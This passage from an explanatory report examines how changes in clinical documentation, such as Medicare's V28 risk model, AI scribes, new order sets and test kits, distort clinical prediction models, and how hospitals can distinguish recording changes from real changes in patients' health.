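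Carlin and colleagues' results for morbid obesity support CMS's explanation of the falling weights. The share of people in traditional Medicare with this diagnosis rose by 53%, compared with a rise of about 26% in national health surveys over a similar period. The retrained weight differed from the one CMS had published, and they suggest that marginal cases had diluted it. Doctors may have carried over coding habits from their private-plan patients, or responded to newer payment schemes within traditional Medicare.

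The growth of private plans can also cause errors in a model that uses records from all Medicare patients. If plan scores were always 14% higher for equally healthy patients, the rise in membership from 37% to 55% would increase the average score by about 2.4% without anyone becoming sicker.

### Models trained before V28

The effect of V28 on an older model depends on whether the model uses the risk score or the diagnosis codes. If a hospital offers extra nursing support to patients with a score above 1.5, switching from V24 to V28 immediately changes who qualifies, even if every code in the records stays the same. The size of the change also depends on the insurer. Three insurers whose V24 scores were nearly 15% above those in traditional Medicare had V28 scores that were 8.6%, 0.5% and 11.8% above.

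A model that uses the codes themselves is affected only if people start to record different diagnoses. MedPAC's figures don't yet show that they have. MedPAC found that coding intensity in 2024 was 8.8 percentage points lower under V28 than under V24, but this compares two formulas for the same year. Under V24, coding intensity still rose by 0.7 percentage points from 2023 to 2024. The 2024 scores use diagnoses from 2023, when insurers had had little time to adapt. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) identifies insurers' response to V28 as a subject for further research.

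If insurers stop looking for diagnoses that no longer raise their payments, older models could underestimate risk. Suppose doctors treat 80 of a plan's 1,000 members for vascular disease, and 20 of the 80 go into hospital within a year. Chart reviewers find milder disease in another 120 members, and 12 of them go into hospital. So do 40 of the remaining 800. A model learns a risk of 16% for members with the vascular disease code (32 of 200) and 5% for the rest. The reviewers then stop looking, and only the 80 treated members still have the code. The model now predicts that about 59 members will go into hospital, but 72 still do.

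As in the blood culture shortage example, the model underestimates the risk in both groups. Researchers don't appear to have tested a clinical prediction model before and after the change to V28, so the size of this error in practice is unknown.

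## Notes drafted by AI scribes

An ambient AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It can change the wording of notes, the number of recorded diagnoses and the billing level of visits all at once, whereas a new billing rule or a chart review changes one part of the record at a time.

### From the conversation to the signed note

The software first separates the speakers and transcribes what they say. A large language model then condenses the transcript into a note. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a scribe built at Singapore General Hospital that labels the speaker and language of each word before OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the note. In Stanford's emergency department, the draft arrives within minutes in four sections: history of the present illness, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. Doctors can place these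 sections in their existing templates, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, so one note may mix AI text with a template's default sentences.

Suppose Mrs Dunn's family doctor uses a scribe at her next visit:

| Step | Content | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | "I get puffed on the stairs, but I always have. My sister has asthma." The doctor listens to her chest in silence. | |
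| Transcript | Both sentences, word for word | The chest examination is missing |
| Draft | Reports shortness of breath on exertion. History of asthma. | "Always" is gone, and the sister's asthma is now Mrs Dunn's |
| Signed note | Reports shortness of breath on exertion. Sister has asthma. Lungs clear. | The doctor has corrected the asthma and added the examination, but hasn't noticed that "always" is missing |

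A model that searches notes for new symptoms could now count breathlessness that Mrs Dunn has had for years.

Real scribes make errors at each of these steps. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that speech recognition at one clinic turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart medicine, into a statement that the patient reported no fun. Software that searches notes for drug names would miss both drugs. The same clinic found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology draft after a patient had talked about their cancer. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* notes that a scribe interprets a conversation as well as transcribing it, so it can omit details, attribute them to the wrong person or invent them.

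AI scribes may omit information more often than they invent it. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 AI-written summary sentences that found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invention rate of 1.47%. Omissions are also harder to correct, because the doctor has to remember what the patient said and notice that it is missing from the note.

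Some of what clinicians record was never in the audio. Hossain and colleagues compared recordings of 45 rehabilitation sessions with the notes the therapists wrote. A panel of five language models judged that the transcripts didn't support 475 of the therapists' 862 statements (55%). For example, therapists had watched how a patient walked or measured the distance. Drafts by Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model, included 64% of the statements that the transcripts supported but only 17% of the others. In simulated general consultations, where notes stay closer to the conversation, the models' drafts captured 77% to 83% of the content of the reference notes. The loss is therefore likely to be greatest where clinicians rely on looking and measuring, unless they say their findings aloud or type them in afterwards.

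### Adoption and trials

Every large US health system in a recent survey had adopted AI tools for clinical documentation, according to *Administrative AI* (2026) by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US organisation that evaluates healthcare technology. But a health system can adopt a scribe without most of its doctors using it. An earlier PHTI report, from March 2025, found that adoption usually reached 20% to 50% once a system had deployed scribes broadly, according to a summary by HMP Global Learning Network, *New report finds AI documentation tools show potential ease burnout*. In a study of five US academic institutions by Rotenstein and colleagues, 1,809 of 8,581 clinicians (21%) were adopters.

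Randomised trials have concentrated on doctors' workload and well-being. Lukac and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025) compared two scribes, Microsoft's DAX and Nabla, with usual documentation. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that both improved well-being scores. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports that they still produced clinically significant inaccuracies. Doctors in the trial, rating from memory, said that these occurred "occasionally", which doesn't give an error rate per note. A second trial in *NEJM AI*, by Afshar and colleagues, also focused on well-being.

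*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a smaller crossover trial by Webb and colleagues, compared notes from 18 emergency physicians who each used both DAX and Abridge, another commercial scribe. On a standard scale of note quality, DAX scored 39 and Abridge 36.5. A hospital that switches from one product to another may therefore change its notes again.

### What clinicians change in the drafts

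The most detailed evidence on wording comes from the University of California, Irvine, which kept both the AI draft and the signed version of each note. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 71,173 pairs of draft and final sections from 34,726 visits between December 2023 and April 2025, in which 241 clinicians used the AI scribe Abridge. The study used a dictionary of 71,386 entries to match everyday expressions, such as "high blood pressure", with clinical ones, such as "hypertension".

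Clinicians mostly shortened the drafts and rarely replaced everyday words with clinical ones. The total number of everyday terms fell by 28.1% and the number of clinical terms by 29.1%, while the variety of terms in each group hardly changed. Direct replacements, such as "glucose" for "sugar", occurred in 5.8% of sections and accounted for about 1% of the everyday terms that clinicians deleted. Clinicians replaced "high blood pressure" with "hypertension" in 10 sections.

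Editing varied by section:

| Section | Everyday terms deleted | Everyday terms added per section | Clinical terms added per section |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of the present illness | 43.5% | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Assessment and plan | 34.7% | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Results | 73.1% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Physical examination | 59.4% | 1.7 | 2.2 |

More than half of the everyday terms in the drafts' history sections remained in the signed notes. A model trained on notes with phrases like "dyspnoea on exertion" may therefore receive text with more phrases like "short of breath on the stairs". But Cho and colleagues compared signed notes with the scribe's drafts, not with notes the same clinicians wrote before they had a scribe. Their figures therefore measure how clinicians edit, and are only indirect evidence of how much the final record has changed.

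Clinicians also varied widely in how much they edited the drafts. Of the 207 with enough sections to classify, 175 removed a net average of about 17 everyday terms per section and 28 removed about 133. The other four signed every draft section without changing the number of terms. Specialty did not explain these differences. Notes drafted by the same scribe in the same clinic can therefore differ in style, depending on who edits them.

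Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied hedging terms, which are words that express uncertainty, such as "likely" and "possible". They used 62,811 pairs of sections from the University of California's pilot of two AI scribes. In the sentences they reworded, clinicians removed 6,990 hedging terms and added 10,381. The most common swap, from "likely" to "possibly", occurred 71 times.

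The researchers then scored whether each change made the text more or less certain. Among the 6,568 sections with a relevant edit, 52% became more uncertain and 38% more certain. The shift toward uncertainty was stronger with one vendor's drafts than with the other's, though the two vendors' users may have differed in specialty. Dermatologists' edits made the text more uncertain on average, while endocrinologists' edits made it more certain.

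This suggests that drafts sometimes sound more confident than the doctor was, but the effect is modest. About 90% of sections had no hedging-related rewording. The word list had 386 terms for greater uncertainty but only 46 for greater certainty, and it included ordinary words such as "or" and "if". The main comparison left out 216,199 sentences that clinicians deleted entirely, which may have contained many hedges.

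A small change in hedging can affect a text model. Suppose a rule-based extractor records a diagnosis when a note says "likely pneumonia" but not when it says "possibly pneumonia". If the scribe drafts "likely" and a hurried doctor leaves it in place, the extractor records a case of pneumonia that it would have missed before AI scribes, when the doctor would have written "possibly".

### Length, detail and number of diagnoses

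The evidence on note length is mixed. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes one study that found shorter emergency notes with a scribe. In another, covering 710 visits, doctors contributed more text with an AI scribe than with a human one. Signed notes may get shorter or longer, depending on what notes looked like before and how much the doctor edits.

Length is also a poor guide to content. In the rehabilitation study, the AI-generated notes averaged 36.9 separate statements, compared with 19.1 in the therapists' notes. Hossain and colleagues also tested a method that checks a draft against the transcript and adds what is missing. The transcript supported about three quarters of the statements it added, although many were details the therapists had chosen not to record. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found a similar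 tendency in 18 pairs of outpatient notes. Raters scored the AI notes higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5, compared with 3.94) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67, compared with 4.83).

More thorough notes change what a recorded symptom indicates about the patient. Doctors who type their own notes usually include a symptom because they thought it worth typing, whereas a scribe may include it only because the patient mentioned it. The doctor's choice to record a symptom is a care-process signal. A more complete note can weaken that signal, much as requiring a lactate test for everyone weakens the signal from a doctor's choice to order one.

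AI scribes can also increase the number of recorded diagnoses. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a study at Texas Oncology in which scribes increased the average from 3.0 to 4.1 diagnoses per visit. It also cites an analysis at Riverside Health in Virginia that found 14% more HCC diagnoses, which raise Medicare Advantage risk scores. Abridge published that analysis about its own product, so it needs independent confirmation.

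Suppose a model multiplies a patient's odds of hospital admission by 1.3 for each recorded diagnosis. An increase like the one at Texas Oncology would raise a predicted risk of 10% to about 13%, even if the patient's health had not changed.

### AI-written text as input to other AI models

Hospitals increasingly use language models to summarise records that already contain AI-written text. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026), AI-written notes made these summaries modestly worse, but copied and template text did little harm.

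The 300 records came from MIMIC-III, a public US database. The models had to write the part of the discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. The inserted AI text summarised the patient's earlier notes. Within each record, it matched the copied text and boilerplate in position and length.

When inserted text made up half the record, the main model's summaries scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy with AI text than with copied snippets, as rated by another language model on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers also used ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the sequence of words in a summary matches the doctor's own version. When inserted text made up a quarter of the record, ROUGE-L was 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points lower with AI text than with copied text in all seven models tested. The model that had written the inserted notes did no better than the other six.

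Liu and colleagues had a model reword the copied notes without changing their content, and this changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.07 points, which could have been chance. AI-sounding wording alone therefore doesn't explain the lower scores. What the AI summaries included, or which facts they emphasised, must have made the difference. With AI text in the record, the main model wrote longer summaries with more statements that were absent from the doctor's version, but the share of statements that contradicted the doctor's version hardly changed. Some of the lower scores may therefore reflect details that the doctor had left out as unimportant, rather than false statements.

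The effect was only about half as large as the variation between repeated summaries of the same record, so a hospital is unlikely to notice it in any one summary. When AI text made up only a tenth of the record, accuracy scores were no lower than with copied text.

The second experiment tested a more worrying kind of error, which Liu and colleagues call diagnostic overcall. A doctor might write that a cancer is unlikely to have returned, and mention it only because the patient keeps asking. An AI scribe might record the cancer's return as a possibility that the doctor is seriously considering.

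To imitate such errors, the researchers had a model reword one passage in each record, then add a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record. The model described this diagnosis as possible or not ruled out. The researchers then compared summaries of two versions of each record, which contained the same reworded passage and differed only in whether they included the added diagnosis.

| Model that summarised the record | Diagnosis often seen with the patient's main illness | Diagnosis rarely seen with it |
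|---|---|---|
| Main model | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Five other models | 5.8% to 31.2% | 2.5% to 23.9% |

Each percentage is the share of summaries in which the added diagnosis reappeared because of the edit. For the main model, the difference between the two types of diagnosis could have been due to chance. When a second AI model wrote the added diagnoses, the main model repeated them about half as often, probably because the second model wrote shorter additions. The two models whose summaries of the original records scored highest for accuracy repeated the most added diagnoses, so using a generally better summariser may not prevent this repetition.

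Nearly all the repeated diagnoses were still described as possible, and at most 0.6% of the summaries in any test presented one as confirmed. The error had little effect on the usual measures of quality. Only two of 70 comparisons showed a change larger than chance would readily explain, and both changes were small. A hospital that monitored only average summary quality would probably miss the error.

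One of the researchers, a clinician, reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from an altered record. He judged 14 of the 24 added diagnoses to be real overcalls and the other 10 to be reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 overcalls reappeared in the summaries, and he thought five of these were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The sample is too small to estimate how often harm would occur.

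The experiment shows that an overcall can spread once it is in a record, but not how often scribes create one. MIMIC-III predates notes written by language models, and the researchers generated all the AI text for the experiment. About 95% of the main AI model's additions used the formal title of a diagnosis code, which doctors rarely do. Each record also went through only one round of changes, but in a hospital one AI summary might become the source for the next.

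The models in the experiment wrote summaries and didn't predict outcomes. A prediction model that counts words could assign a patient a higher risk because of an overcall, even one that says "possible." If a hospital feeds AI summaries into a prediction model to save on processing, the unsupported diagnosis could reach that model without the sentence that introduced it.

### The evidence on billing

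*Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*, published by PHTI in October 2026, warns that administrative AI is raising costs under current payment rules. Pennic (2026), in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*, reports that after one health system introduced an AI scribe in its clinics and emergency departments, level 5 visits by established patients rose by 5% and level 4 visits by 7%. Average revenue rose by $1,004 per clinician per month.

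PHTI's April report gives the same numbers and cites a KLAS Research study of Suki, a commercial scribe, as their source. HIT Consultant identifies the health system as McLeod Health. Suki hosts the study on its website, and the result comes from one Suki customer, so it is weak evidence about scribes in general.

Pennic also writes that claims data show an immediate surge in billing when a health system turns on the software. PHTI's April report, however, attributed the account of an immediate rise to insurers at a workshop, and said that claims data did not yet show the full effect because of reporting delays. The institute's director told Axios that month that good data for 2025 were not yet available.

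Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI enabled scribing* reports that the share of visits billed at high levels at health systems that adopted scribes rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones. HLTH (2026) notes that the data cover six systems from 2018 to 2024. That period includes the 2021 change in visit rules and several years before scribes were common. In the national figures from Epic's research arm, the share of visits at level 4 or 5 rose by about 16 points for new patients and 13 for returning ones between January 2017 and June 2023. The increases at the six systems are therefore about what one would expect without scribes.

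The best evidence comes from a study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), because it includes a comparison group. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. They compared the change in billing for each physician who adopted a scribe with the change over the same weeks among physicians without one. They measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare uses to set fees according to the work and cost of a service.

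Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week, an increase of 5.8% according to UCSF. They also saw 2.8% more patients, so roughly half of the increase came from extra visits rather than higher billing per visit. At Medicare rates, the increase is worth $3,044 a year per physician, or about $250 a month, which is a quarter of the McLeod figure, although the two systems may have used different prices. Insurers did not reject adopters' claims more often.

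The two groups' billing had followed similar trends before adoption, which strengthens the comparison. But physicians chose whether to use a scribe, and those who wanted one may have been about to change how they worked anyway. Holmgren and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the additional RVUs reflect more care, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing for more than the visit justifies).

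The main reply to the critics is that doctors used to leave out work they had done. Dai and colleagues argue that busy clinicians often omit long-standing conditions and understate how complex their decisions were, so a rise in billing doesn't necessarily mean upcoding. The rehabilitation recordings support part of this argument, because the therapists left out much of what was said, but the recordings don't show that the missing details would have justified a higher payment. The Blue Cross analysis of hospital coding is disputed on the same grounds, and billing totals alone don't settle the question in either case.

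As with CDI programmes, the additional codes can distort a model's predictions even if the codes are accurate. Insurers' responses can change the data again. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began to lower many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. PHTI adds that several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after doctors and state regulators opposed them. Two identical visits may therefore have different levels in claims data because the patients have different insurers or the visits took place a few months apart.

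### Two kinds of notes in one hospital

None of these studies compared a deployed prediction model's performance before and after a hospital adopted scribes, and the way hospitals introduce scribes makes that comparison difficult.

At UCSF, 44.6% of the physicians adopted an AI scribe during the study, but only 15.2% of the visits were with a physician who had already adopted one. Physicians also chose when to use it, and at Stanford, emergency doctors decided visit by visit. One doctor's notes from a single shift can therefore include some written with the scribe and some without, and the proportion changes from month to month.

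Suppose 40 of every 1,000 clinic patients go into hospital within a year. Suppose also that doctors who type their own notes mention breathlessness only when it worries them, while AI scribes mention it whenever a patient brings it up.

| | Typed notes | Scribe notes | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with "breathless" in the note | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Hospital stays among them | 20 (20%) | 30 (10%) | 25 (12.5%) |
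| Hospital stays among the others | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | 10 of 700 (1.4%) | 15 of 800 (1.9%) |

A model trained on typed notes would predict about 76 hospital stays per 1,000 patients with scribe notes, nearly twice the real number of 40. Retraining it on both kinds of notes would correct the total for the whole clinic. But the new model would predict 29 stays per 1,000 patients with typed notes and 51 per 1,000 with scribe notes, although the real number is 40 in both groups. Equally healthy patients would receive different predictions because of how their notes were written. If more doctors then adopted the scribe, the total would become wrong again.

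In practice, patients whose notes are drafted by a scribe would probably differ from other patients. A doctor might use the scribe for long conversations about several illnesses but turn it off for a quick prescription renewal. Any text that marked a note as AI-drafted would then also be a sign that the patient had more complicated problems. Stanford's notes include a statement that the doctor told the patient about the recording and reviewed the draft. A model that counts words could learn to associate this statement with higher risk. If the hospital later made the scribe standard for every visit, the statement would appear in everyone's notes and the model would overestimate risk for patients with simple problems.

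The use of AI scribes also varies between hospitals. PHTI cites government data suggesting that hospitals without these tools are more often small, rural or independent. A model trained on recent notes from large health systems may therefore have been trained on many scribe notes, while a small rural hospital that buys it still has doctors who type their own.

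## Telling a change in recording from a change in patients

When a model's predicted risks suddenly rise, the patients may have become sicker, or staff may have started recording care differently. Sicker patients may need more beds and nurses. If only the recording has changed, staff should stop relying on the model until someone corrects it.

### Why routine monitoring can mislead

The most direct check is to compare predictions with outcomes, but outcomes arrive late. Nobody can fully check a prediction of hospital admission within a year until the year is over. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) adds that the outcome may be in another health system's records. If the outcome is itself a record entry, such as a diagnosis code, a change in recording may alter it along with the model's inputs.

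The AUROC can barely change while predicted risks become badly wrong, as in the example of the compulsory lactate test, so monitoring the AUROC doesn't solve this problem.

Drift software compares a model's current inputs with earlier ones, so it can detect a change without waiting for outcomes. However, an alarm shows only that something has changed, not why. Butler and colleagues point out that different causes can produce the same statistical pattern but need different solutions. For example, a rise in recorded body mass index could mean that patients have gained weight, or that a clinic has started weighing them instead of asking what they weigh.

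Tests on past records can also leave out the situations in which a model fails. Noori and colleagues logged every prediction of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. In the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign of concern. The predictions came from different patients at different times, so some of the difference may have other causes.

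BEACON's developers had tested for this problem before deployment and found only a minor effect. But their test excluded times when blood pressure or lactate measurements were missing, which is when old results matter most.

### Tracking the recording itself

A hospital can start by measuring how its staff record care, separately for each ward or clinic and each week:

| Part of the record | What to track | What could change it |
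|---|---|---|
| Laboratory orders | Orders per 100 patient-days, share placed at night | New order set, quality rule, shortage |
| Vital signs | Gap between readings, entries per field | Fewer night checks, wearable monitors |
| Notes | Length, share of template or copied text | Template revision, AI scribe |
| Diagnoses | Number per visit or stay | CDI programme, new payment model |

These figures are available within days, but sicker patients also have more tests and diagnoses. The hospital therefore needs anchors, which are measurements that depend on patients' health and hardly on recording habits. Deaths within 30 days of admission are a good anchor if the count includes deaths outside the hospital, because transfers to hospices then don't affect it. But the hospital has to wait 30 days for a complete count, and deaths are few enough that in a group of 1,000 patients, chance alone could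 easily move the number from 50 to 40 or 60.

Results from automatic analysers can help distinguish a change in patients from a change in recording, provided the patients are tested under a fixed rule. If a standing order has everyone on a ward tested for creatinine at 6 a.m., the share of those results that are abnormal should rise when patients are sicker, but not when doctors order more tests at other times.

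Even an analyser's results can change for technical reasons. Noori and colleagues describe a hospital admission model at Clalit, an Israeli health organisation. In mid-2023, monitoring of the model's inputs flagged a shift in lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged cells release. Investigators traced it to a new test kit introduced that March. The effect on predictions was small. In a simulation of the following 18 months, predicted risk was wrong by more than one percentage point for about 1% of patients. To recognise such changes, a hospital should use several anchors that don't share a kit. If only one anchor shifts, its kit is a likely cause.

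### Dates and comparison wards

A hospital can compare the date of each sudden shift in its data with a calendar of known changes to things such as order sets, templates, software, coding rules and test kits. A jump on the day a template changed suggests a change in recording, because illness in a large population usually changes over days or weeks. But outbreaks can be abrupt, and staff may take months to adopt a new tool.

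The calendar should also include the date the model went into use. In Bern, staff ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of BEACON's circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues caution that a patient's deterioration could have prompted both the alarm and the test.

A comparison with wards that didn't change provides stronger evidence:

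effect of the change = (after − before, changed wards) − (after − before, unchanged wards)

One method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in a group where recording changed with the change in a group where it did not. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a cold winter. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is more plausible for two medical wards than for a medical ward and a maternity ward. A hospital that introduces a template or order set one ward at a time can use the wards that don't have it yet as the comparison group.

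### A sudden rise in March

Suppose a hospital's model predicts death within 30 days of admission and uses lactate orders as an input. In early March, predicted risks jump on the medical wards and drift software flags the lactate input. Flu is also going around. The analysts put together these figures:

| | Medical wards, February | Medical wards, March | Surgical wards, February | Surgical wards, March |
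|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a lactate order | 10% | 30% | 8% | 9% |
| Predicted deaths per 1,000 patients | 50 | 80 | 20 | 22 |
| Abnormal creatinine at 6 a.m. | 20% | 21% | 15% | 15% |
| Actual deaths per 1,000 patients | 50 | 53 | 20 | 21 |

Daily lactate orders jumped on 3 March, when the medical wards started using a pneumonia order set that includes the test. The surgical wards didn't get the order set, and their orders hardly changed. Predicted deaths rose by 30 per 1,000 patients on the medical wards and by 2 on the surgical wards. If flu added 2 per 1,000 on both, the order set accounts for the other 28 on the medical wards. If flu instead raised risk by the same proportion on both, the surgical wards' 10% increase implies that flu accounts for 5 of the 30 and the order set for 25.

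A real flu outbreak might not have shown up in the surgical wards, because flu patients go mainly to medical wards. The creatinine results make an outbreak less likely, because severe flu should have put more results outside the normal range. By early April the analysts have good reason to suspect the order set, although the last March patients won't reach 30 days until the end of the month. The death rate then turns out to be 53 per 1,000 instead of the predicted 80, which supports their suspicion.

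As a final check, the analysts delete the lactate tests that came from the order set and rerun the model on the March records. It now predicts 52 deaths. Doctors would have ordered some of those tests anyway, so the correct prediction is probably a little higher. This check is possible only if the hospital has kept the model's inputs and recorded the source of each order. Noori and colleagues propose a standard log, MedLog, that stores the inputs, output and model version for every prediction.

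If flu had been the cause, doctors would have placed most of the extra orders individually, the creatinine results would have worsened, and deaths would have risen towards 80. The two causes can occur together, and then the analysts could only estimate how much each contributed. It makes sense to decide whether to retrain the model only after working out what caused the change.

### A thousand prediction tasks in insurance claims

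*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) looked for such breaks in the claims of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It covered 242 outcomes between 2015 and 2020: 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of procedures. Counting each outcome in each year separately gave 1,010 prediction tasks.

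For each task, the study tested two models on the current year's data, one trained on the previous year's data and one on the current year's. A task counted as shifted if the newer model's AUROC was significantly higher, by more than 0.01. This is better than watching for a fall in one model's AUROC, which can happen by chance or because a year's patients are harder to rank. Watching one model can also miss a shift. In 2020, the old model for colonoscopies had a higher AUROC than the year before, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better still. Watching for a fall missed 61 of the 98 shifts that the two-model test found.

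Those 98 shifts made up 9.7% of the tasks, and 62 of them occurred in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Ji and colleagues also used a program to search for groups of patients for whom the old model did worse. It found at least one such group in 93.0% of tasks. The program looked for the worst-affected patients, so this result doesn't mean that most predictions were wrong. However, the test considered only ranking, so a model that overestimated everyone's risk by the same factor would have passed.

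Some of the shifts came purely from changes in recording. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories switched to a newer formula for estimating kidney function from creatinine and recorded the result under a different code. A model trained in 2017 could correctly predict poor kidney function and still be scored as wrong, because the result was no longer recorded under the old code. When the researchers merged the codes, the share of patients with a low result was stable from year to year, and the 2017 and 2018 models performed equally well.

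In 2019, the share of heart failure patients who had an inpatient consultation fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to Medicare no longer paying for these consultations.

The pandemic changed both patients and records. Claims for diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol fell in 2020, but prescriptions for common drugs for these conditions rose. Ji and colleagues infer that about as many people were ill as before but fewer visited a doctor. Prescriptions help show whether illness or recording changed, but they are an imperfect check because doctors can also change how they prescribe.

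The study could identify these shifts only afterwards. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a live version would have to wait for outcomes.

### What current tools can separate

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, present a free Python library that divides records into batches, such as months or hospitals, and measures how much they differ. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

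distance = √(½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*))

*P* and *Q* are the two distributions, *M* is their average, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution departs from another. On the medical wards, lactate orders rose from 10% to 30% of patients, which gives a distance of about 0.22. The distance would be the same if the rise had come from an outbreak that tripled the number of patients who worried a doctor.

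The library plots each month as a point, with similar months close together, so a sudden break appears as a gap. It also trains new models on each period and tests them on the others, which shows whether a break affects prediction. These tests don't use the hospital's own model, and the developers suggest checking calibration separately.

One of the library's features comes closer to distinguishing a change in recording from a change in patients, because it plots the inputs separately for people with and without the recorded outcome. The developers simulated 96,000 records in which hospital staff coded gestational diabetes (diabetes that starts in pregnancy) carelessly for two years. The plots showed many women with the diagnosis but low fasting glucose, which suggested a coding problem. The developers had planted this error, so real errors may be harder to recognise.

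The developers of dashi also used the library to analyse the text of 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain. It found a sharp break at the end of 2014, which they attribute to new protocols and a new storage system. It found another in March 2020, whose source they haven't yet identified. The date suggests the pandemic, but it doesn't show whether the callers' problems or the dispatchers' notes had changed. Another monitoring tool, Evidently, generally compares one current batch with one reference batch, field by field, according to dashi's developers. That comparison doesn't identify the cause of a change either.

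Tools that monitor text can at least describe in words what has changed. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) monitored AI scribe drafts and doctors' edits in a rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, for 60 days before and after a known software update. In one version of their monitor, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about what has changed. The monitor then bets that the answers for new notes will differ from those for 30 older notes, and raises an alarm when its winnings pass a threshold. It found that doctors were less often restructuring drafts or deleting unnecessary text, which matched rheumatologists' reports of better drafts. A version that compared numerical representations of the text was faster but harder to interpret.

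Such monitoring is useful because vendors often update scribes without announcing it, so the hospital's calendar would not include the update. But the researchers warn that the monitor may identify something that merely accompanies the real cause, and that experts still have to interpret its results.

To check whether the software that reads the notes has also changed, a hospital can rerun it on a fixed set of old records. Since the records are the same, any different answers would mean the software has changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends a similar check for AI systems that grade other clinical AI. It adds that clinicians should also review new cases, because a fixed set can't show how well the system handles current patients.

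Sometimes the data can't show whether the patients changed or only the recording did. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes a hospital assessment form that may display the previous answers to staff. Predicting that each answer would stay the same was right about 96% of the time, but the study couldn't determine whether patients were stable or staff had left old answers in place. The form also changed during the study, so answers about suspected infection from before and after the change weren't comparable. Having someone re-examine a sample of patients without seeing the old answers would help show how many answers were out of date.

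### US monitoring rules

US rules do little to reveal a change in documentation. Since January 2025, certified EHR software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the data the tool was trained on and how its developer would maintain and monitor it. A hospital could use these facts to work out that a model predates its new note template, but it would not learn from them when the template changed.

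In October 2026, the health department's technology office (ONC) finalised a rule that eliminates these "model cards" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

The FDA regulates some prediction software as medical devices, but Congress exempted certain decision-support software in 2016. The agency revised its guidance on that exemption in January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* says the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements for certain prediction software, a policy called "enforcement discretion."

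FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) is the federal document closest to the problem. In it, FDA asked how hospitals and companies detect changes in the performance of AI devices already in use, and what should trigger a closer look. FDA listed clinical practice, data inputs and workflow among the possible causes of these changes. But the document is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy, so it doesn't require anyone to track how staff record care.

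## Removing, keeping or modelling the recording process

A developer who expects staff habits to change can leave care-process signals out of a model, include them and keep correcting the model, or train the model to predict those habits. Researchers have tried all three on real records, but much of the evidence comes from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center.

### Leaving the signals out

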